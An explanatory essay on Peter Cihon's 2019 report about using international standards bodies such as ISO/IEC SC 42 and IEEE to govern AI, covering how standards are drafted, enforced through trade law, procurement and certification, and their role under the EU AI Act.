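# Peter Cihon's 2019 Report on International Standards for AI Governance

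## What the report argues and the standards bodies it relies on

*Standards for AI Governance*, by Peter Cihon, is an April 2019 technical report on whether the organisations that write international technical standards could help govern artificial intelligence. Cihon argues that they could, in part, and that AI researchers and laboratories should start participating in their work. A month after the report appeared, the members of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, endorsed AI principles. In a July 2019 post for UNU, *AI & Global Governance*, Cihon described these principles as the first international agreement of their kind.

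### Standards and the bodies that write them

A standard is a published, agreed specification for a product or for how an organisation should work. IEEE 802.11, the Wi-Fi protocol, is probably the standard people use most. It lets a laptop from one maker connect to a router from another. ISO 668 sets the dimensions of shipping containers, so that a container packed in one country fits the ships and cranes of another. Standards are voluntary unless something else, such as a law or a contract, makes them binding.

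ISO (the International Organization for Standardization) and IEC (the International Electrotechnical Commission) are private international bodies whose members are national standards organisations. In 1987 they formed a joint committee for information technology, JTC 1, which by Cihon's count had published about 3,000 standards, ranging from programming languages to the JPEG image format. JTC 1's subcommittee for AI, SC 42, dates from 2017–18. China and the United States both wanted to lead it, and according to the UNU post they settled on an odd compromise, with an American secretariat, a chair who was a US employee of the Chinese company Huawei, and a first meeting in Beijing.

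The IEEE (Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers) is a professional association whose standards arm is known mainly for Wi-Fi and Ethernet. In 2016 it began the P7000 series, on ethics in autonomous systems. By early 2019 this work was further along than SC 42's. Cihon still thought SC 42 was the better place for long-term effort, mainly because governments write ISO standards into regulation and he could find no case of them doing this with IEEE standards.

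Cihon also considered other institutions that could host AI standards. He thought a treaty organisation like the International Atomic Energy Agency might suit AI well, but left its design to others. Outsiders tend to get further with reforms that fit existing institutions, and a later agency could take over existing standards. Popular software libraries such as PyTorch are also standards in a sense, but the groups behind them have no experience of global monitoring or enforcement. Cihon set aside the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's telecoms agency, because its remit had historically been narrower.

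### Where the report came from

Cihon wrote the report as a research affiliate of the Center for the Governance of AI, then part of the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied large-scale risks to humanity. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that supports such research, paid for the work. Most writing on standards is about trade and compatibility, whereas Cihon focuses on "advanced AI", by which he means systems much more capable than those of 2019 but well short of general human-level intelligence. He addresses AI researchers and the leading labs, and one of his main complaints is that they are nearly absent from the standards committees.

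After the report, Cihon led AI and cybersecurity policy at GitHub, the code-hosting company, and then joined the US government. *Peter Cihon*, an undated TechCongress biography, lists him as senior advisor at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in charge of industry partnerships and standards development. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It was called the US AI Safety Institute until Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it, according to MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

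It is uncertain whether Cihon still holds the post in December 2026. NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists* (2026), the programme of a May event on AI incidents, lists him as a presenter of the introductory session. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, reported departures from the centre, the lack of a permanent leader, and a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

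### The case for using standards

In 2019, governments were competing for AI firms and researchers. Cihon fears that they will offer incentives without strengthening oversight, so that countries with light rules put pressure on others to loosen theirs. This can happen even if no firm moves abroad or threatens to. He says the possible harms range from biased systems to threats to human survival.

The premise that countries will race to the bottom is weaker than the main text suggests. In a footnote, Cihon grants that scholars seldom observe such races, because policy and corporate investment both have considerable inertia. He replies that inertia is less likely when the stakes are as high as AI's. That may be true, but he gives no support for it. Much of his case doesn't depend on the premise, though. Even if no country loosened its rules, national regulation would still fit badly with a technology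 whose developers work across borders.

Cihon argues that standards could help first by spreading good practice. A standard for robustness, or for making a system fail safely, can help firms adopt methods they would not have worked out themselves. If adoption also shifts funding away from opaque and unsafe methods, standards for today's systems would lower the risk from later ones. Routines can also become part of a lab's culture if people carry them out often enough.

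Cihon also wants standards to build trust among competitors. A standards committee gives rivals somewhere to agree on definitions and measurements before they attempt anything harder. He cites the ozone agreements as a precedent, in which the Vienna Convention set a general framework and the Montreal Protocol later added real obligations. This is good evidence that small agreements can lead to large ones, but weaker evidence for standards committees in particular, since both ozone agreements were treaties between states. Cihon adds that a lab that publicly commits to a standard gives others partial information about its practices without revealing all its research.

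The remaining aim is efficiency. Common standards lower trade barriers and save firms from duplicating one another's work. In AI, they would let developers deploy a system in many countries and let moderately skilled staff run it consistently. Cheaper deployment then draws more money into research and development, and the problems with this aim start with that added investment.

### Four kinds of standard

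How much of this happens depends on why firms would follow a standard. Cihon therefore classifies standards by what they describe and by what firms stand to gain from them. A product standard covers the thing made, and a process standard covers how an organisation works. Firms adopt a network standard in their own interest, because it is more useful the more others use it. An enforced standard curbs harm to others, and firms have reason to ignore it unless someone rewards or compels compliance. The table gives an established example of each combination and an AI project that Cihon placed in the same category in January 2019.

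| Kind | Established example | What keeps firms to it | AI project in January 2019 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Network, product | IEEE 802.11 (Wi-Fi) | A device that departs from it cannot connect to the others | SC 42's concepts and terminology |
| Network, process | ISO 9001 (quality management) | It makes contracts and supply chains across borders easier | IEEE P7003, on algorithmic bias |
| Enforced, product | Forest Stewardship Council rules for paper | Outside certifiers check the supply chain | IEEE P7009, on fail-safe design |
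| Enforced, process | ISO/TS 15066 (robots that work beside people) | It helps firms to meet their duties under safety regulations | IEEE P7004, on certifying how organisations govern children's data |

(The report prints the robot standard's number as ISO/TS 15006, which is a slip.)

Certification is a third party's formal statement, after an audit, that a firm or product meets a standard. Firms seek it for network standards too, as a signal to customers and partners, so certification does not show which kind a standard is. For example, Cihon lists ISO/IEC 27001, on information security, as a network standard, although tens of thousands of firms are certified to it.

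Some of Cihon's classifications are debatable. The report counts the IEEE's project on algorithmic bias as a network standard, presumably because it offers methods that a firm might want anyway. But the people harmed by a biased system are often not its buyers, so a firm that finds the fix expensive has much the same reason for skipping it as a factory has for not filtering its smoke. On that view, the project belongs with the enforced standards.

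The typology shows the importance of distance from the market. A customer can refuse to buy a machine that lacks a safety certificate, but it is much harder to imagine one refusing a product because of how a lab ran an experiment two years before the product existed. Cihon concludes that an enforced process standard for safety in basic research is unlikely to appear unless the AI community deliberately works to create one.

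### Why some standards need enforcement

Cihon compares the problem of enforced standards to a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, though both would prefer that neither did. He gives no figures, so the numbers here are only illustrative. Two labs each decide whether to take a costly precaution.

| | Lab B takes precautions | Lab B skips them |
| --- | --- | --- |
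| **Lab A takes precautions** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **Lab A skips them** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If Lab B takes precautions, Lab A gets 3 by doing the same and 4 by skipping them. If Lab B skips them, Lab A gets 0 by taking precautions and 1 by skipping them. Lab A therefore does better by 1 if it skips precautions, whatever Lab B does, and the same is true for Lab B. So both skip them and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by taking them.

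Suppose only complying labs receive a benefit *b*, such as a government contract or a lower insurance premium. If its rival is careful, a lab gets 3 + *b* for taking precautions and 4 for skipping them. If its rival skips them, the lab gets *b* for taking precautions and 1 for skipping them. Precaution is therefore the better choice in both cases when *b* is greater than 1. A penalty of more than 1 on labs that skip precautions would have the same effect.

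Others must be able to withhold the benefit from labs that skip precautions. If every lab gets *b*, skipping precautions still leaves a lab better off by 1. Sloppy auditing also weakens the incentive to comply. If a lab that skips precautions has an even chance of getting the certificate anyway, compliance adds only half of *b* in expected benefit, so *b* must exceed 2 for compliance to be the better choice. It therefore matters who checks compliance. Cihon notes that self-certification, where a firm declares its own compliance, is common, and that a regulator can act later if the claim proves false.

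The two labs in the example hurt each other, so both would gain from a rule that bound them. Real cases can be harder. When the harm falls on outsiders, as with pollution, the firms may have no shared interest in a rule, and the demand for one has to come from elsewhere. Cihon names governments, companies and public pressure as possible sources.

A network standard works differently because nobody has to enforce it. Suppose two firms are choosing between two radio protocols, and each gets 3 if they choose the same one and 0 if they don't. Once both use the same protocol, a firm that switches alone drops from 3 to 0, so neither has a reason to switch. The firms may still disagree beforehand about which protocol to use, if one would give the first firm 4 and the second 2, and the other would do the reverse. But the firm that gets 2 would still rather match than get 0.

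### Would efficiency speed up a race?

Cihon raises an objection to his own argument, which is that if standards make AI cheaper to deploy, more money goes into research, progress speeds up, and developers who fear coming second have more reason to cut corners. He cites a 2013 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, in which rival teams can trade precaution for speed. He replies briefly that standards can also help with this problem if they cover safety and are enforced, and by building trust among developers.

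Cihon's argument about trust doesn't work in the game he chose, because a lab that is certain its rival will take precautions still gets 4 by skipping them and only 3 by matching them. Trust starts to matter only if the lone defector gains less. If that payoff were 2 instead of 4, perhaps because the lab's own leaders fear an accident, each lab would prefer to be careful as long as it expected the other to be. A credible shared standard could then lead both to take precautions. Repeated dealings might have a similar effect if each lab could see what the other was doing and respond. Cihon does not try to answer the empirical question of which of these situations real developers are in.

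By the arithmetic above, enforcement would work, but if the safety community does nothing, it is likely to come well after the standards that make AI cheaper and faster to deploy. Those are mostly network standards, which firms write and adopt on their own. Standards that would restrain a reckless lab need someone to fund them or compel compliance.

A better defence appears elsewhere in the report, where Cihon observes that standards work will make AI development more efficient whether or not anyone intervenes. If that is right, staying away would not slow development and would give up the chance to shape the other standards. This is a decent reason to take part, but not a reason to count efficiency as a benefit. Cihon does not estimate how large the speed-up would be. It may well be small compared with the effect of money and computing power, which would greatly weaken both the objection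 and the promised benefit.

### The limits Cihon concedes

Cihon has fairly modest expectations of standards. His example of success, the environmental management standard ISO 14001, had reached 171 countries by 2017 without solving the larger environmental problems, and he expects something similar for AI. In the UNU post, he adds that malicious actors could disregard a voluntary standard and that businesses prioritise the standards their transactions require. He also worried that governments would politicise the standards bodies, and saw signs of this in trade tensions and the pressure on Huawei.

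The report's most serious concession is that Cihon found no precedent for standards governing approaches to fundamental research, although there are many for products and development processes. The closest match he found was functional safety, a family of methods for assessing an operation's risks and reducing them to a tolerable level, which engineers apply to cars and nuclear reactor software. Functional safety standards do not apply directly to cutting-edge research, and he claims only that, with concerted effort, they could guide the development of new ones.

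## How AI standards are written and who takes part

A proposed standard on safe AI research would go through the same procedure at ISO and IEC as one for bar codes, and would probably take years. Experts would write the text, but national standards bodies would vote on it, which limits how much the researchers Cihon discusses could achieve by taking part.

### From proposal to publication

A project often begins as a preliminary work item, a study that may lead to a formal proposal. At its April 2024 meeting in Seoul, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (2024) registered one such item on removing identifying details from training data, backed an Indian expert as editor, and asked its manager to call for other experts.

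Under the ISO/IEC Directives, the two bodies' procedural rules, a formal proposal needs approval from two-thirds of the participating members that vote. In a committee as large as SC 42, at least five of them must also commit experts to the work. Participating members are national bodies with a duty to vote, while observing members follow the work and can comment.

Experts in a working group then write the first draft. BIS, India's standards body, explains to its experts that later drafts go to all the member countries, which respond through their mirror committees (the national groups that follow an international committee's work). The examples below come from the June 2026 version of ISO's catalogue of SC 42 projects.

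| Stage | What happens | An SC 42 project at this stage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Working draft | Working-group experts write the text | Assessing the reliability of AI systems |
| Committee draft | Countries comment | Addressing risks in generative AI |
| Draft International Standard | Countries vote and comment | AI that nudges people's choices |
| Final draft | Countries vote yes or no | Human oversight of AI systems |

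The vote on a Draft International Standard lasts twelve weeks. The draft passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members that vote approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against it. A final draft is necessary only if the text still needs technical changes. Technical specifications and technical reports, which have less standing than full standards, skip the Draft International Standard stage.

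Members review a published standard at least every five years and can confirm, revise or withdraw it. Sometimes they act sooner, as when SC 42 replaced its 2021 collection of AI use cases in 2024. By June 2026, SC 42 had approved work on a third edition.

ISO typically allows two or three years for a project. New projects on its June list have 24 or 36 months (ISO, 2026), although a standard for describing financial contracts, on its February list, has 18 (ISO, 2026). SC 42 has often needed longer. The committee set up an advisory group on managing AI in October 2019 and approved a project a year later (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024). The resulting standard, ISO/IEC 42001, came out in December 2023, 38 months after approval, according to Connected Automated Driving's *Standards List*. A specification on explainability took nearly five years, from the decision to hold a ballot in October 2020 to publication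 in September 2025. The Seoul project on training data had not reached a committee draft by June 2026.

### Experts and consensus

Cihon thought this process gave individual researchers unusual influence. Researchers in a UN expert group can only advise, legislators may ignore their testimony, and joining a regulator usually means giving up research. In a standards working group, researchers can keep their jobs while writing rules that governments and customers may later impose on an industry. Standards bodies also expect people to argue on technical grounds, and a country's vote against a draft counts only if it comes with technical reasons.

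Cihon also valued standards bodies' experience in reaching consensus. At ISO and IEC, consensus means general agreement, with no sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important group. It doesn't require unanimity, and small changes to a text are often enough to win over objectors. He hoped this experience would help settle which AI research was mature enough for a standard. But he acknowledged that nobody had yet tried to reach consensus on safe procedures for advanced AI research.

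Cihon's argument applies better to drafting standards than to approving them. One expert in a small working group can have a large effect on the wording. But ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 has more than 800 experts, according to its *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025), and national bodies can reject a text even if the experts who wrote it support it. Cihon also points out in a footnote that technical arguments can support several versions of a standard, each benefiting different parties.

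Consensus also makes it easier to agree on standards that place little burden on anyone. Few firms will object to a shared vocabulary, but labs would probably keep opposing a rule that made them delay risky experiments, if they took part in writing it. Researchers may therefore have the least influence over the enforced standards that Cihon thought most needed their help.

### SC 42 or IEEE

Anyone could join an IEEE P7000 working group by contacting it. Cihon still preferred ISO/IEC's SC 42, partly because governments had more say there. Earlier research suggested that state involvement had made enforced standards more effective. ISO had already spread many standards of this kind around the world, while IEEE had no comparable experience.

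Cihon recommended two IEEE projects to researchers. P7001 would define measurable levels of transparency, which he thought might one day help monitor agreements on advanced AI. P7009 would set out how to design a system that fails safely, and how to test and certify that it does.

IEEE finished both the transparency standard, IEEE 7001-2021, and the fail-safe standard, IEEE 7009-2024. The transparency standard grades a system separately for different audiences, such as its users and accident investigators. The series also includes IEEE 7000-2021, on handling ethical concerns during design, and IEEE 7003-2024, on algorithmic bias. In early 2019, Cihon expected the lower-numbered projects to need about another year, which was too optimistic. The fail-safe standard took about seven years from its authorisation in 2017, despite IEEE's simpler entry rules and early start.

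### Ways to take part

Cihon wrote that influencing standards requires technical expertise, money, timely information and knowledge of how the institutions work, a list he adapted from *The New Global Rulers*, a 2011 book by the political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli. AI researchers had expertise and money, but they didn't know what the committees were doing or how to intervene. As a first step, he suggested joining OCEANIS, a forum where standards bodies and other organisations discuss autonomous systems without writing standards themselves.

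People usually take part in SC 42 by joining a national mirror committee, which prepares their country's comments and votes. The American one belongs to INCITS, the US committee for information technology standards. Any US national materially affected by the work could join for a fee of several hundred to several thousand dollars a year. The British one is ART/1, at the British Standards Institution. National bodies also appoint the experts who sit on SC 42's working groups, so joining a mirror committee can lead to a place on a working group.

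International membership organisations can become liaisons. A liaison to the full committee can propose standards, comment on drafts and nominate experts to working groups, but cannot vote. Cihon urged the Partnership on AI, a forum founded by leading AI firms to develop good practice, to apply for liaison status.

JTC 1 also lets approved organisations write a specification elsewhere and submit it directly to a vote of national bodies as a "publicly available specification", or PAS. By 2019, more than 100 standards had come through this route. The process could suit AI safety work because a few researchers could try out a method before a large committee negotiated over it.

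Cihon cites the C programming language from Bell Laboratories, Adobe's PDF and Microsoft's Open XML document format as precedents for bringing in outside work. They show that a company's specification can become an international standard, but PDF and Open XML went through a fast-track procedure separate from the PAS route. OpenDocument, a consortium's rival to Open XML, is a better example of the PAS route.

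When ISO was considering Open XML, Microsoft placed its experts on several national committees, and they influenced the discussion at ISO. Cihon takes this to show what one motivated company can achieve, but it is also what people have in mind when they complain that industry controls standards.

### What SC 42 has produced

In January 2019, SC 42's trustworthiness group was drafting three technical reports and no standards. The reports covered bias, the robustness of neural networks, and trustworthiness in general. Cihon thought researchers could probably do the most good on the robustness report.

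SC 42 has since published all three. The robustness report became the first part of a series. The second part covers formal methods, which use mathematical proof to check how a network behaves across a range of inputs. A third part, on statistical methods, was still a draft in June 2026. The trustworthiness group has also gone beyond reports on general concepts, with publications in 2024 on functional safety and on keeping automated systems controllable, according to slides from ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42.

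The committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, has grown a lot. The figures below come from an archived ISO page, the later catalogue, and the committee's *SC 42 Strategic Business Plan* (2022), *JTC 1/SC 42 Business Plan* (2024) and 2025 plan. "Published" includes technical reports and specifications.

| Date | Published | In development | Participating members | Observing members |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
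| December 2020 | 6 | 22 | 31 | 16 |
| 2022 | 14 | 29 | – | – |
| September 2024 | 32 | 44 | 40 | 25 |
| September 2025 | 40 | 61 | 49 | 26 |
| June 2026 | 43 | 49 | – | – |

(The 2024 plan also gives 45 participating members in one place, but 40 fits its total of 65 countries. The fall in projects after 2025 may only reflect a different way of counting, since the last row is a count of catalogue entries.)

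SC 42's output is less demanding than its total of 43 publications suggests. Five are on big data, a programme that SC 42 took over from another group, and twelve have "overview" or "guidance" in their titles. Still, the committee was mostly defining its terms in 2019, and it now publishes methods for testing AI systems and requirements for the firms that audit them.

### Whether the leading labs take part

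In 2019, Cihon found that Google and Microsoft were the only leading AI organisations on the US mirror committee, and that none sat on the British one. He also found very few volunteers from leading AI organisations in IEEE's groups, although he based this on observing one group and interviewing the chair of another.

In December 2020, SC 42 had eight outside organisations as liaisons, including the Partnership on AI. ISO now lists 26 at committee level, including IEEE and MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks. None is an AI lab, but liaison status is for international organisations, and companies normally take part through national committees. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind may therefore be involved without appearing on ISO's list.

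Membership lists don't reliably show who takes part in writing the standards. BIS's *List of Experts registered in sub-groups of JTC 1/SC 42* records that some of the Indian experts had stopped responding and that one no longer worked for the organisation he was there to represent. Similarly, Google's seat in 2019 doesn't show that DeepMind's researchers were involved in the drafts. Cihon warned that large firms' standards teams may focus on products rather than research.

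### Competition between the US and China

Cihon expected governments to fight harder over AI standards as the market grew, and used 5G mobile networks as his example. A single worldwide 5G standard benefits everyone, but companies with patents in it can collect fees from others that use it. By one estimate he cites, the American firm Qualcomm owned about 15% of 5G patents, and Chinese firms, led by Huawei, owned about 10%. Huawei also got its preferred coding method into part of the standard. In 2018, the US government stopped a foreign takeover of Qualcomm after officials warned that it could let China expand its influence over 5G.

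Cihon thought that the stakes in AI were smaller, at least in the short term, but that China's activity would draw other countries in. He warned countries against staying away by citing the American machine tools industry, which ignored international standards and declined, while its German and Italian competitors took part and stayed strong. The example is suggestive at most, since an industry can decline for many other reasons.

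China now presents its work on AI standards as a national achievement. In November 2026, its market regulator announced that the country had led the development of 78 international AI standards, 29 foundational and 49 for particular industries, according to People's Daily Online's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026). The Chinese newspaper reporter 付 (2026) wrote in *我国牵头研制29项人工智能基础共性国际标准* that the 29 foundational ones were developed at ISO and IEC, and described a shift from active participation to leadership.

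It is hard to tell how much control this involves, because the regulator's figures cover standards still in development and neither article defines "leading". If all 29 were in SC 42, they would make up almost a third of its 92 published and unfinished projects, but some may belong to other committees. China's role in drafting has probably grown. When SC 42 reappointed the editors of eleven projects in October 2020, only one project had a Chinese editor, while four had British ones. Even so, in late 2024 a Chinese expert led only one of SC 42's five main working groups, and Americans held the posts of chair and committee manager. Project leaders also need votes from other countries.

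Some of China's work is also the kind of cooperation Cihon wanted. The regulator says China and several other countries developed a guideline on risks in generative AI, such as deepfakes and model poisoning. This is probably the generative AI project in the table of stages above.

The US has competed for influence too. A February 2019 executive order made leadership on technical standards a priority. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration complained about Chinese companies' attempts to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance, and called for the US to use its position in standards bodies to counter authoritarian influence. CAISI has since started an initiative on standards for AI agents.

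Cihon was right that governments would treat AI standards as a contest, but the contest is still much less intense than the 5G dispute, perhaps because standards for vocabulary or management procedures generate little in patent fees. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026) listed the US, China and Russia among the 25 participating members for its May plenary in São Paulo.

### Speed, representation and expertise

Slowness is the easiest criticism of the process to support. In June 2026, more than three years after ChatGPT's release, SC 42's amendments adding generative AI to its basic terminology and its machine learning framework were still drafts. Its project on red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, was at an early stage, as was its project on what AI incident reports should include.

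The *ICTSCC Annual Report 2024* from NSAI, Ireland's standards body, describes an online drafting platform as a way to make standards work quicker and more efficient. The platform may save editors time, but it won't shorten a twelve-week vote or resolve a disagreement. Delay matters less for definitions and management procedures, which can stay useful for years, than for a test of what the newest models can do, which may be out of date before countries vote on it.

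Another criticism is that industry dominates, because companies can pay people to attend meetings for years. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *Strategic Business Plan* (2025) counts more than 4,500 experts from 47 national bodies but doesn't show who employs them. JTC 1 has responded by recruiting more widely. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2025) discussed a paper on how national bodies involve consumer groups, and SC 42's liaisons include Consumers International and the European Trade Union Confederation. More than a third of the national bodies in SC 42 are from developing countries, which can vote if they are participating members. Consumer groups and unions with liaison status cannot vote. Access to the drafting is also a concern in Europe, where the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) deals with the bodies writing standards to support EU law.

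SC 42 also seems short of people who work on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. In a plan from September 2025, its working group on computational methods listed a "potential AGI related topic" for five or more years ahead, which means 2030 at the earliest. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. The committee does seek outside ideas through its liaisons and through free workshops held twice a year.

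Cihon would probably see the shortage of well-informed researchers as a reason to join, since one can make more difference in a group that has few. But the labs would have to spare that researcher for several years, and frontier researchers' time is expensive.

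## How voluntary standards spread and become binding

Firms can ignore a standard even after national bodies approve it. Cihon suggests using trade rules, national law, government purchasing and multinational companies to change that, but concedes this will not be easy. The market began spreading AI standards before the law did. European law has more force, but most of its duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet.

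### Trade rules

The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (the TBT Agreement) requires member governments that regulate a product to use international standards where they exist and are effective and appropriate, either in compulsory regulations or in voluntary national standards. This requirement also applies to older laws, so a new ISO standard can expose an existing regulation to challenge. Members notify one another of their regulations and can raise concerns or start a dispute.

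Disputes are rare. According to WTO figures that Cihon cites, members had sent about 25,000 notices, raised 473 concerns and brought six disputes by 2015. Governments may settle most disagreements by talking, or they may not think a case is worth the trouble. Cihon adds that few disputes had ended successfully. Some observers thought China's national standards for cloud computing and big data departed from international ones to help Chinese firms, but no country had challenged them at the WTO.

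The agreement's scope is a bigger problem for AI. It covers products and their related processes, which excludes standards for fundamental research. Scholars also disagree about whether it applies to software with no physical form, since WTO rules may treat such software as a service. A government can depart from an international standard when there are urgent problems of safety, health, the environment or national security, if it immediately notifies the WTO and explains why. Governments could plausibly cite such problems with advanced AI, and they can also decline to regulate at all.

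Cihon suggests that WTO institutions could moderate a race to the bottom. But the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade may restrain strict countries more than lax ones, because its purpose is to remove barriers to trade. If SC 42 published a weak standard for testing AI products, an exporting country could cite it against an importer that demanded more. The importer would then have to make the case that the standard was ineffective for its aims.

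### National law and government purchasing

A government can also write a standard into its regulations, which legally requires firms to follow it. Cihon lists Brazil, China, India, Singapore and South Korea among the countries that use international standards this way. But each government decides whether to regulate and which standards to use, so national rules can still differ, which he wanted standards to prevent.

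Governments can make compliance with a standard a condition of their purchasing contracts without passing a new law for each standard. Only complying suppliers then get paid, which is the kind of exclusive benefit that changed the result in the two-lab example. EU rules direct public buyers to draw on European or international standards where they exist, and an optional WTO procurement agreement encourages its parties to use international ones.

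The US Department of Defense can make voluntary standards binding on its contractors. As Cihon describes it, the manager of a software project decides whether to use a standard and, if so, cites it in the request for proposals, writes it into the contract and judges the contractor's work against it. For ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288, a standard on engineering complex systems, the department tells managers to tailor the requirements to the project and drop any that are out of scope.

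This discretion keeps irrelevant requirements out of contracts, but it also lets a manager in a hurry drop useful ones. Purchasing also has little influence on a lab that earns most of its money from private customers.

### Multinational companies

Large companies can require their suppliers to meet standards, much as governments do with contractors. They may also adopt standards themselves to satisfy customers, reduce their liability in lawsuits or get cheaper insurance.

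Cihon also expected these companies to spread rules across borders. A company that must follow a strict rule in one large market may find it cheaper to follow the rule everywhere. It then has a reason to lobby other governments for the same rule, so that local competitors bear the same costs. After the US passed environmental regulation, the chemical company DuPont lobbied for a global ban on ozone-depleting chemicals. Cihon thought the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, was spreading in a similar way.

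Both examples began with a law, so they are weak evidence that companies will spread a voluntary standard. DuPont also stood to gain sales from a ban because it could make substitutes for the banned chemicals. An AI company that would not gain from a costly rule might lobby against it in the country that adopted it, or sell a different version of its product there. Cihon's mechanism seems most likely to work when the market is too big to leave and separate versions are expensive to maintain.

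### What certificate counts show

The report's best evidence that voluntary standards can spread comes from two process standards. In 2017, firms in 159 countries held nearly 40,000 certificates for ISO/IEC 27001, on information security. ISO 14001, on environmental management, had more than 360,000 certificates in 171 countries. Rivalry between the United States and China evidently did not prevent companies in both countries from adopting ISO data security standards. Cihon notes that Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft had adopted them, as had Alibaba and Tencent.

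ISO 14001 is the more impressive case because certification could cost more than $100,000 per facility. Many of the firms that paid for it were middling and didn't market themselves as green. They gained a better reputation with environmental regulators, which suggests that a voluntary standard works best when there is already a regulator whose opinion matters to firms.

But these certificate counts don't measure whether pollution or data breaches fell. ISO 14001 requires a firm to set environmental objectives and manage its work towards them, but it sets no limit on emissions. Firms that were already well run may also have found certification easiest, so certified firms could look better than uncertified ones even if the standard had no effect. Measuring the effect would require comparing similar certified and uncertified facilities before and after certification. The country totals are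 even less informative, since a single certificate adds a country.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and its auditors

ISO/IEC 42001, which SC 42 completed in December 2023, applies the same approach to AI. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines for managing the AI an organisation develops or uses.

The organisation first decides which of its activities the system covers. It must then write an AI policy, assess and treat the risks, and consider how its AI could affect individuals and society. An annex lists 38 controls on topics such as data quality, documentation and suppliers. The organisation records which controls it applies and justifies any omissions. It also has to audit itself, have senior managers review the results, and correct any problems.

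For certification, an outside auditor checks the documents, then interviews staff and samples records for evidence that staff follow them. The auditor might pick one AI system and ask for its risk assessment, the name of the person who approved it, and proof that the promised fixes happened. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for the certification bodies. It adds to the general rules for certifiers, for example on what auditors must know about AI and how much time an audit needs.

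In November 2024, Amazon Web Services (AWS) announced a certificate covering four services: Bedrock, which gives customers access to AI models; Q Business, a workplace assistant; Textract, which extracts text from documents; and Transcribe, which turns speech into text. Anthropic announced one for its AI management system in January 2025. Both companies were certified before ISO and IEC had published the rules for auditors.

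No law required either company to do this. The TBT Agreement probably doesn't help ISO/IEC 42001 spread, because the standard concerns how an organisation is run and has little to do with a particular product's characteristics. The motive is more likely commercial, since business customers already ask cloud companies for ISO/IEC 27001 certificates, and an AI certificate offers similar assurance about a newer risk. If so, ISO/IEC 42001 belongs with Cihon's network standards.

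A certificate doesn't show that a model is safe. The auditor examines how the company manages AI, but doesn't independently test whether a model will deceive its users or help someone build a weapon. The company also sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, so two certified labs can make very different decisions about the same model. A lab could find that its new model is good at cyberattacks, record the finding, and release the model after senior managers accept the risk, all while following every procedure the auditor checks.

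The 2024 AWS certificate covers only some of the company's AI services, and a lab may release several models between annual audits. Still, a certificate means an outsider has confirmed that somebody is responsible for AI risks and that the company has working routines for managing them. This is useful, especially if Cihon is right that routines can shape a lab's culture.

### Harmonised standards under the EU AI Act

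The EU AI Act is a much harder test of whether standards can become binding. The high-risk uses listed on the European Commission's *AI Act* page include software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides who gets a loan, and AI used in robot-assisted surgery. Companies that provide such systems will have duties in areas such as risk management, data, human oversight and accuracy. If they breach these duties, they can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

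The Act describes the duties in general terms and leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards, an approach the EU has used for products since 1985. The European Commission described the procedure in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Commission requests a standard from one or more of the three recognised European standards organisations, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. They write the standard, and the Commission checks it against the law and the request. If satisfied, the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

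That reference gives the standard its legal effect. In its 2025 request for AI standards, the European Commission explained that a high-risk system that follows a cited standard is presumed to conform with the Act's essential requirements, as far as the standard covers them. Companies may comply in another way, but most will prefer the standard because otherwise they have to show that their own method satisfies the law's general wording.

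An SC 42 standard doesn't create this presumption by itself, because it hasn't gone through the European procedure. CEN and CENELEC can adopt an ISO/IEC text as a European standard, but the Commission still has to assess and cite it. ISO/IEC 42001 would be an awkward candidate because it lets an organisation choose its own objectives and acceptable level of risk, while the Act requires companies to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate may help a company prepare for the Act, but it isn't legal proof of compliance.

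### Late standards and a delayed law

CEN and CENELEC set up their joint AI committee, JTC 21, in June 2021. The Commission sent them a first request in 2023, before the Act was final, and an amended one in 2025. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) examines the working documents from January 2026. The table lists the seven main drafts and four supporting documents.

| Subject | Number | Role |
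| --- | --- | --- |
| Quality management | prEN 18286 | Main |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Main |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight | prEN 18229-1 | Main |
| Accuracy and robustness | prEN 18229-2 | Main |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Main |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | Main |
| Quality and governance of datasets | prEN 18284 | Main |
| System logging | prEN ISO/IEC 24970 | Supporting |
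| Evaluating language processing | prEN ISO/IEC 23282 | Supporting |
| Evaluating computer vision | prEN 18281 | Supporting |
| Measuring performance on tasks such as classification | ISO/IEC 4213, second edition | Supporting |

Of the main drafts, only the one on quality management had completed its public enquiry, the stage at which national bodies consult and vote. The other six hadn't started theirs. To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided to publish six of the most delayed drafts directly after a positive enquiry vote, and aimed to finish in the last quarter of 2026.

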